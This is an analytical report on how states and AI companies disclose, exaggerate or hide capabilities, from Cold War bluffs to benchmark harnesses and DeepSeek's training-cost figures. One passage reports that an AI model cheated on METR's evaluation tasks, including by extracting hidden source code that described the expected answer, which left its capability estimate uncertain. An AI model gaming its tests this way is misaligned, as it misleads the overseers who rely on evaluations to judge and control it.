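Governments sometimes disclose a capability to provoke a rival into a costly response instead of deterring it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) gives the example of two very expensive Soviet air defence systems, the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile. The Soviet Union built them to stop fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service, and they were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States used. Mahnken, who ran a Washington defence institute, suggests that the United States should deliberately provoke such spending. It could reveal abandoned projects, or it could bluff by making unfinished ones look nearly ready or hinting at capabilities that may not exist.

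He would decide case by case, asking how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly and cheaply it could find a counter, and whether the revealing state already has a next step ready. A company that releases one AI model while training a better one already has that next step under way.

The best-known case of such a bluff is the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four American missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984. The interceptor missed its target, a dummy warhead, in the first three tests but hit it in the fourth, and the United States appeared to have shown that it could shoot down Soviet missiles. In 1993 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had rigged the fourth test and fooled the Kremlin and Congress.

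The Pentagon had planned to deceive Moscow. Mahnken writes that the test directors meant to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the early interceptors missed by too much. Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. According to their report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test. It never told Congress about the plan. The fourth interceptor did hit its target, guided by its own infrared sensor and not by a hidden beacon. But the Pentagon had made the target easier for that sensor to see and did not disclose this. The test therefore made the system look more capable against real warheads than the evidence justified.

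There is little evidence that the test itself misled Soviet leaders. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who said they treated President Reagan's statement on missile defence as a real threat, which shows that they feared American technology in general. The Pentagon's reasons for giving up the deception are more informative. It did so because the system was hard to present as reliable after two misses, and because Moscow might have begun to doubt real American achievements if it had discovered the trick.

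Mahnken doubts that the United States could outspend China as it did the Soviet Union, whose economy was much smaller. It is also harder to provoke wasteful spending in AI. The Soviet Union got little use from interceptors built for the wrong bombers, but a rival that responds to an American bluff by buying chips and training models will have useful chips and models. The rival might also try to keep up by using sabotage to slow the United States down.

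### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu used a mathematical model of crisis bargaining to study when a state should reveal a secret weapon. They chose a model partly because most states hide or exaggerate their strength, which leaves an uneven historical record (text republished by The Republic of Agora, 2024). Any list of famous bluffs has the same problem, since historians hear less about the ones that nobody discovered.

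A state might reveal a cyberweapon to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. For example, a government might briefly shut down a port's computers instead of firing on its ships. But a rival that knows these reasons could take the demonstration as a sign that the government expects to lose a conventional fight.

Mahnken is more sceptical about disclosure during a crisis. He thinks a new weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons for a conflict that has already begun, and that disclosure works better in peacetime. He writes that China revealed its DF-21D anti-ship missile gradually, which created doubt among its rivals without alarming them into a concerted response.

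If a country waits for a crisis to reveal its progress, a rival may do something reckless before it learns what it faces. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces tried to signal to the Soviet submarine B-59 with depth charges, grenades and machine-gun fire. They did not know that it carried nuclear weapons, which the Soviets had loaded in secret. According to Air University, the American Air Force's centre for military education, a senior officer on board had to persuade the captain to stand down.

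### What a leader in AI could reveal

A government can reveal that an AI system exists and what it does, how its developers built it, or how the government plans to use it. These disclosures have different effects.

| What the leader discloses | What revealing can gain | What revealing can cost | What hiding can gain | What hiding can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (what the system can do) | Deterrence, allies, investment | Rivals repair weaknesses, speed up, or strike | Surprise, and time to finish | Rivals provoke a state they think is weak |
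| Method (how it works) | Proof that experts can check | Rivals copy it | A longer lead | Less outside scrutiny, slower research |
| Intention (what it is for) | Reassurance, if rivals believe it | Less freedom later, and a hint that the system exists | Freedom to change plans | Rivals assume the worst |

A state can reveal that it has a capability while keeping the method secret, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. The defence secretary announced the technology in 1980, partly to answer criticism of the government for cancelling a bomber. The Pentagon kept the first operational stealth aircraft secret until 1988, five years after it entered service. According to claims reported by Green and Long, American intelligence also fed Moscow false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a way to counter stealth, although Mahnken writes that they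 had been increasing their air defence budget by 8% a year. Secrecy also added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the second American stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber.

An AI that attacks computer networks may be easier to reveal than Green and Long's argument first suggests. The rival can repair any flaw the AI finds, but if the AI can keep finding new ones, the state can replace what it loses, and the rival cannot counter the general ability without rewriting much of its software. A leader could therefore give up a few flaws to prove that the AI works without losing much. This would be a mistake if the AI had found only a few flaws and was unlikely to find more.

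The right choice also depends on whether the system is finished. Because a country can't retaliate with a half-trained model, disclosing an unfinished project has most of the drawbacks in the table but little deterrent value.

The capabilities that impress observers may also differ from those that would matter in a conflict. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked invincible, with their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships hid better weapons inside the hull. Similarly, foreign leaders may be more impressed by an AI that makes convincing films than by one that improves chip designs.

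### Do rivals behave more safely if they know who is ahead?

Knowing about a lead may also affect how carefully each side develops AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that teams that know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

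*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that must choose between racing and pausing to work on safety. A state that races against a rival that pauses is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of its AI, which would harm both states. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to a state, its rival winning safely is worth 0, and losing control causes harm C.

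If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. When the outcome depends closely on capability, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%, so it will race unless C is at least 1.6. When the outcome is harder to predict, racing raises its chance only to 68%, and the state will keep to a joint pause if C is at least 0.8. Roussel and colleagues conclude that doubt about whether superintelligence can be built makes a pause easier to sustain.

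Their model leaves out doubt about who is ahead. They conjecture, in line with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that such doubt would also favour a pause, and a calculation with their formulas supports this. Suppose one of the two states would win 80% of the time if both raced or both paused, but neither knows which state that is. With the more predictable outcome, each will keep to a joint pause if C is at least 1.15. If they learn who is ahead, the leader will pause almost regardless of C, but the laggard will pause only if C is at least 3.1. If C is between those values, proof of the lead would end the pause, because the laggard would then expect to do better by racing.

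In these models nobody can attack anybody else, which is a serious limitation because Debs and Monteiro found that hidden investment in weapons can lead to war. Uncertainty about the gap could therefore reduce the risk of accidents while making mistaken strikes more likely.

In some cases that Roussel and colleagues describe, both states prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. The leader then has good reason to let its rival see that it has stopped a training run, even if it hides how good its best model is. Proving this without revealing something about its capabilities would be difficult, because inspectors who confirm that a data centre is idle also learn how many chips it contains.

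### Promising not to use the lead

The hardest thing for a leading country to communicate is what it intends to do once it is far ahead. Patell and Guest use their signalling games to ask how a restrained United States, one that would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten a rival's survival, could convince the rival that it is not aggressive.

A country cannot show that it is restrained by spending money, because an aggressive country would spend more to appear restrained. Suppose a war would cost each side 10, and an aggressive United States would gain 50 by subjugating its rival. A restrained United States would spend up to 10 to be believed, because avoiding the war would save it 10. An aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would also gain the 50. Any sum large enough to deter an aggressive government from sending the signal would therefore also deter a restrained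 one. The same is true of payments that continue whatever the government does later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

Tying hands is more promising, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 50 to restrain an aggressive government. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which may not be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

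Patell and Guest call part of this difficulty the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. An election may bring in a more aggressive president, or the same president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A rival that is sure today's American government is restrained may still attack if it thinks a later one might not be.

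Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States subjugated it and 10 if it went to war. It would then strike if it thought the chance of subjugation was above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it is at least 90% sure of American restraint, and Washington would find it very hard to make it that confident.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 40% chance that the United States is on track to gain one if it is. The rival then sees a 20% chance that the United States will have the advantage, and it will hold back even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would abuse that advantage. A modest reassurance could be enough. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch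 up needs to believe a promise only for as long as the American advantage lasts.

In this example, Washington would undo much of its reassurance by proving its lead. If it convinced the rival that it was on track, the rival would tolerate only a 20% chance of abuse instead of 50%. Measures meant to reassure can also alarm a rival. For instance, Patell and Guest propose tighter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that this could lead rivals to think such weapons are close. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because a change in oversight rules is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

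Secrecy does little to calm a rival that is already suspicious, and the leader seldom knows how suspicious its rival is.

The leader could also hand over something valuable that it gets back only if it keeps its promises. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But the United States might attack the host at the same time as it attacked its rival, and the value of the chips might be small compared with the gains from dominance. The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026 also show that other states might destroy the chips before anyone had broken a promise. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and doubt that the United States would accept it today.

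### Telling only the rival, or a neutral body

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by disclosing its progress to its rival in confidence. Fewer third countries would learn that the technology works. The rival's leaders could also adjust their policy without public embarrassment, which Khrushchev could not do after Gilpatric's speech in 1961.

But a private claim is easy to disbelieve. Green and Long note that if a state tells a rival it can find the rival's submarines but doesn't show how, the rival probably won't believe it. Patell and Guest likewise treat private assurances of restraint as cheap talk, although they think regular contact gives a rival some evidence about the other side's priorities. A private promise is also less binding, because voters and allies cannot punish a government for breaking a promise they never heard.

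A neutral body could make the leader's claim about capability more believable. It might write a set of programs with hidden flaws, run the leader's model on them, and tell the rival how many flaws the model found. The test would show what the model can do without revealing the leader's method or any flaw the leader might want to exploit. Both governments would have to trust the body's staff, who would become an obvious target for spies.

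Like a public release, the test would show only the minimum that the leader can do. Patell and Guest write that a rival would be fully reassured only if it knew that the systems it had been shown were harmless and that no others existed. A neutral tester could help check that the systems shown are harmless. To confirm that there are no others, inspectors would have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country, which governments would find much more intrusive than a test.

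Confidential proof would frighten the rival's leaders as much as public proof, so it would be just as dangerous for a leading country whose system is unfinished.

The leader could instead give its rival a list of flaws that its model had found in the rival's power grid. The rival could check and repair each one, and would learn that the model can find such flaws without learning how it does so. The leader could then no longer use those flaws in an attack. But an aggressive government that expected a decisive advantage anyway could give them up too, so the rival would learn much more about the model's abilities than about the leader's intentions.

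## How do companies' claims about their AI distort what governments believe?

Companies make claims about their AI to impress investors and customers, and keep secrets mainly to protect their products. Foreign intelligence analysts have to work with what the companies say and what they withhold, though neither is aimed at them.

### Why companies overstate

A company that exaggerates its AI progress can raise money on better terms, sign up more customers, recruit researchers who want to work for the leader, and win government contracts. If the exaggeration also persuades a foreign government that a dangerous system is close, the company still gets these benefits, but its whole country shares the risk of sabotage.

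American regulators have punished the crudest cases of "AI washing", which WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024) describes as overstating one's use of AI to attract investors. On 18 March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but did not have that technology. It also found that Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement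 Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) calls these the SEC's first explicitly AI-related actions against investment advisers.

The SEC cases show that companies have a motive to exaggerate their AI, but Delphia's claims did not concern foreign militaries. The law the SEC applied protects investors, and a foreign government misled by a company has no regulator to complain to. The claims that would matter to such a government are also harder to judge, because most of them are accurate but incomplete.

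### Why companies hide

Companies keep their training methods secret from competitors and hold back some abilities that criminals would use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 1 September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a foreign laboratory tests Fable's ability to break into networks, its results will therefore reflect the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

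In that case the tester can see the model refuse, but Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, describes a limit that users cannot see. The company made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier models, for instance at building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, to avoid helping competitors who were willing to break its terms of service. A government that tested how well Claude could do AI research would get a result that was too low. Analysts who had read the card would know the result was too low, but not by how much.

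Lonergan points out that even developers who call their models open do not fully disclose what went into them, and that companies' interests may differ from those of the governments that rely on these companies for deterrence. A government might want to show a rival what the country's best model can do, while the company that built the model wants to keep that secret.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The opening of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on a test called ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. The test puts a model into simple, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all the games.

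The foundation that runs the test published two scores the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they came from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% under a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. With that second harness, it scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

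Both scores are accurate, but they answer different questions. A government that wants to know what a rival could do with the model today should look at the best system anyone can assemble around it. To learn how fast models are improving, it should compare them under the same harness. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the standard harness, and Astra's score under that harness was eight times as high. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison across harnesses, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, spread widely, including through The Next Web's own launch coverage. That comparison made the improvement look nearly thirteenfold.

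Analysts who dismissed the higher score as marketing could also have been wrong. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July, scored 30.16% under the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its own harness raised the same model's score to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but The Next Web reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If these claims are right, a model with an official score of 30% could already solve almost the whole test, and a government that relied on the official score would have badly underestimated it. OpenAI had complained of the same problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch.

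Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by 5.20 that afternoon, and later 4.2% again. Some changes favoured OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Still, an analyst who saved the page while it showed 2% would have recorded about half the rate OpenAI settled on.

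### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

Anthropic said on 17 September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, a figure that bears more directly on fears of superintelligence. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, and called the index a prototype.

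Two of Anthropic's safety documents from the same summer are more measured. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace.

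These statements are consistent. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time and so go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the remaining work would also have to go almost one and a half times as fast, and people still have to do some of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

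A foreign analyst who saw only the 26% could easily imagine something more dramatic, especially since Hendrycks has proposed AI research without human involvement as the red line for sabotage. Outsiders have no good way of checking how near a company is to that line. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies like itself. A company also has different incentives in different documents. It may want the public to notice how fast AI is changing, but a finding that its model had crossed a danger threshold would raise awkward questions about its precautions. A reader of only one document could get the wrong impression even if Anthropic was honest in both.

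### Eleven hours or 270

Outside testers have no stake in a model's sales, but they may not be able to give a government a firm number either. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

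| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first would place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last is nearly seven working weeks. A rival government could quote the highest figure to justify alarm or the lowest to reassure itself, and truthfully cite an independent tester either way.

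METR concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this view partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores from OpenAI. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR reported working under similar terms on an earlier OpenAI model, whose time horizon it estimated at between 75 and 350 minutes.

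METR examined Anthropic's claims about automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For the review, Anthropic supplied a private document that included results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Such outside reviews make a company's claims more believable to anyone who trusts METR, but a suspicious foreign government may not trust METR, and it cannot see the private evidence for itself.

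### One announcement, many reports

Some news outlets changed the wording of Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, as could happen to any company figure, including a DeepSeek cost claim or a plan for a giant data centre. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the company's word in quotation marks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) said that Claude "drives" the work. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, tied the figure to building Anthropic's next models. Raj's headline, *AI is now building AI*, left out both the company and the percentage. In Turkey, Yeni Safak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* cited the *Washington Post*, described Claude as "directing" the work, and attributed the number to an internal review,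 which makes a company blog post sound like a reporter's discovery.

Most of these articles also reported that Claude was not working fully autonomously. But counting Mint's, all six came from one source, and numbers can also change as outlets repeat them. In June, The Next Web's headline on *When AI builds itself* gave the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude as 80%, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. An analyst comparing the headlines might mistake them for two separate measurements and conclude that the share was rising.

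Counting several reports of one claim as independent evidence can be enough to cause a mistaken strike. In the earlier example, a claim that 60% of distant rivals would also make raises the government's estimate from 5% to 7%, still below its 10% threshold for striking. If its analysts count two reports of that claim as separate evidence, the estimate rises to 11% and the government strikes. Six reports would raise it to 37%.

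A trained analyst would not count several newspaper articles based on one press release as independent evidence. The mistake is easier to make when a diplomat's cable, a remark by a business contact and a think-tank paper are all based on the same press release but don't mention it. Praise from an outside expert can also be less independent of the company than it looks. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling it "the best model we've ever tested". The foundation was similarly enthusiastic in its own account, but added that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence.

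Software may make the problem worse. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI that can process vast amounts of public material to support strategic decisions. Such a system could treat a widely repeated claim as a well-supported one unless its designers teach it to trace where stories come from. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing false material to mislead Western analysts, who might then have to tell planted stories from ordinary commercial exaggeration.

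### When a rival treats a company as its state

The best evidence that a company's work can change a rival military's behaviour concerns AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from before and after AlphaGo. Xiao used the synthetic control method to separate AlphaGo's effect from general growth in interest in AI. This method combines data series that the event should not have affected into an artificial series that matches the real one up to the event, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. Xiao found a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China. The finding, mentioned earlier, that PLA researchers saw DeepMind's strength as American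 comes instead from a close reading of the texts.

DeepMind belonged to an American company, but its laboratory was in London, so the researchers were crediting the United States with work done largely in Britain. Some of their other conclusions were more reasonable. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the PLA saw AlphaGo and AI's success at poker as proof that AI could be applied to wargames. One Chinese wargaming system, AlphaWar, was inspired by a later DeepMind program that played the computer game StarCraft.

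Xiao's result is limited evidence about deterrence. Publications show what military researchers wrote about, which may differ from what Chinese leaders believed or what their intelligence services told them. AlphaGo was also a real achievement that millions of people watched, and if the PLA overestimated anything, it was the American government's control over the technology. The study therefore shows that a foreign military will respond to a company's success, but not how it would respond to a company's exaggeration.

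American writers make the same connection about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". There is some basis for this. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 338 organisations that had won AI-related contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups. American AI companies also sell to their own military. But a contract gives an army only what it has paid for, which may be much less than the supplier can do. An analyst who treats the company and the state as one will count the company's unreleased models, and its boasts about them, as part of the rival's military strength.

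### How well scepticism works

Outsiders soon challenge companies' exaggerated claims. On the day Astra launched, Buntz (2026) gave both of its results in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the higher one depended on OpenAI's harness. Within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Astra's coding ability and found it level with two existing Claude models and behind a third.

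Foreign militaries can also try released models themselves. *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, published by The Citizen, reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones. People who use a model every day can judge it without relying much on its launch announcement, but they learn much less about what the company is holding back or how much of its research the AI is doing. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and track key metrics, which would help governments willing to trust those evaluators.

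Habitual scepticism has also led to errors, because even test designers have underestimated progress. The ARC Prize Foundation expected AI to need many more moves than people to solve its games, even when it succeeded. Under OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Anthropic notes that models went from reproducing about 20% of the published research in one test to mastering the test within fifteen months. It also notes that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because METR's tasks were not long enough. A government that routinely discounted companies' claims over this period would have missed some accurate warnings.

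Nobody has shown that commercial hype about AI has distorted any published intelligence estimate. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments keep their current estimates secret. Historians could study the errors of the missile gap only after the United States declassified the documents.

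## How should rivals read Chinese model and chip announcements?

Some observers have read several Chinese companies' announcements as messages from the state, partly because of their dates. Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Her department ran the export controls that were supposed to keep China from making advanced chips. Huawei did not describe the phone's processor, but engineers who took the phone apart found that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, which was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow.

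Many commentators concluded that US export controls had failed when Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in 2023, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Three weeks after the release, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers. Taking the phone apart could show that a factory can make the chip, but not how many of its chips work or what each one costs. In 2025 CSIS still expected Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to stay at 7 nanometres, or a flawed 5, for many years, because they cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

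DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. AI policy researchers Heim and Huang wrote that month that DeepSeek had clearly timed the release to shake American confidence, as Huawei had with its launch during Raimondo's visit, but that the technology was real. Other commentators said DeepSeek had fabricated its results as Chinese propaganda. CSIS calls this "simply false", since researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of them.

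DeepSeek's R1 was a surprise mostly because it was Chinese. CSIS found that its efficiency followed a years-old trend. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier and that it beat R1 on the reported tests, though Google had reported only three. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed Google's model.

At its annual conference in September 2025, Huawei published a schedule for its Ascend AI chips, with a new generation due in each of the next three years. The announcement came the day before Trump spoke by telephone with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and it suited those in Washington who argued that export controls were only helping China learn to do without Nvidia. But rivals cannot test a schedule as they can a finished chip. That February, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told Xi that he was less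 worried about chips, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Ren had reason to sound confident in front of his head of state. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that by December 2026 Chinese industry still struggled to supply enough computing power for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips could sustain long training runs.

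Moonshot's Kimi K3, the most striking Chinese release of 2026, ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July but had fallen to ninth by September. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so its models look closest to the leaders just after a launch and then fall behind until the next one. An analyst who measured the gap in July would find it smaller than one who measured it in December, even if both countries were progressing at the same speed. A better measure would be how many months earlier an American company had released a model as good as K3.

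### How a true figure became a false belief

DeepSeek's most influential claim was the $5.576 million training cost in its December 2024 report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The report calculated this from 2.788 million GPU-hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Running 2,000 chips for 58 days would use about that many GPU-hours, which fits the two months that DeepSeek reportedly took.

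The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks them with standard formulas. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, and a common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. That makes 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported, and the formulas then predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours. V3's training was still very efficient, since Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

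DeepSeek said in the same report that the sum, about $5.6 million, covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. The sum also left out the cost of buying the chips, paying the staff and serving users. Someone who already knew how to build V3 could have repeated the run for that amount, but working out how to build it cost far more. The other published figures measure different things.

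| Amount | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | The final training of V3, at rental prices | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| $294,000 | The further training that turned V3 into R1 | DeepSeek, September 2025 |
| About $1.6 billion | All the servers of DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
| $944 million | Running those servers | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

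The qualification disappeared as people repeated the number. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives $5.6 million as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Sam Altman had said in 2023 that training OpenAI's models cost much more than $100 million, and readers compared DeepSeek's single run with such totals. Patel and colleagues put the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 American model, in the tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that the real ratio was much smaller than fifty. Many people also applied V3's figure to R1, the model in the news. Even the researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, at first wrote that the cited numbers were "not yet true", then explained that he mostly meant the public's reaction, because DeepSeek had stated the limits itself.

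A government that took $5.6 million as the whole cost of a frontier model would have to suspect every data centre with 2,000 good chips of hiding a serious project, and would get many false alarms. It might also give up on controlling chips, even though DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that bans on advanced chips were his company's main problem and that money never had been. His statement is better evidence than most of what others later said about DeepSeek, because he made it before the company was famous and it did not flatter the company.

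DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 eight months after releasing the model. Patel and colleagues had suspected that it kept quiet because the amount of computing would reveal that it had more chips than people thought. The $294,000 it reported in the journal *Nature* comes to 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, about 5% of what V3 took. If that is accurate, DeepSeek's silence hid very little computing, though the figure may leave out experiments, as V3's did. NDTV's *China's Deepseek Says Its Hit AI Model Cost Just $294,000 To Train*, a Reuters story, reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. At the same rate, that accounts for about $82,000, so the total must include other work.

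### Which chips did DeepSeek use?

The dispute over which chips DeepSeek used is harder to resolve because an honest answer might have revealed a breach of American export controls. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then designed the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and could legally sell it in China until October 2023. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s. CSIS notes that if DeepSeek had said it used H100s, it would have been admitting to something illegal under American law.

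The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is its methods. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of them make the most of slow connections between chips, which an engineer with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to attempt. This makes it likely that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but does not show that the company owned no other chips.

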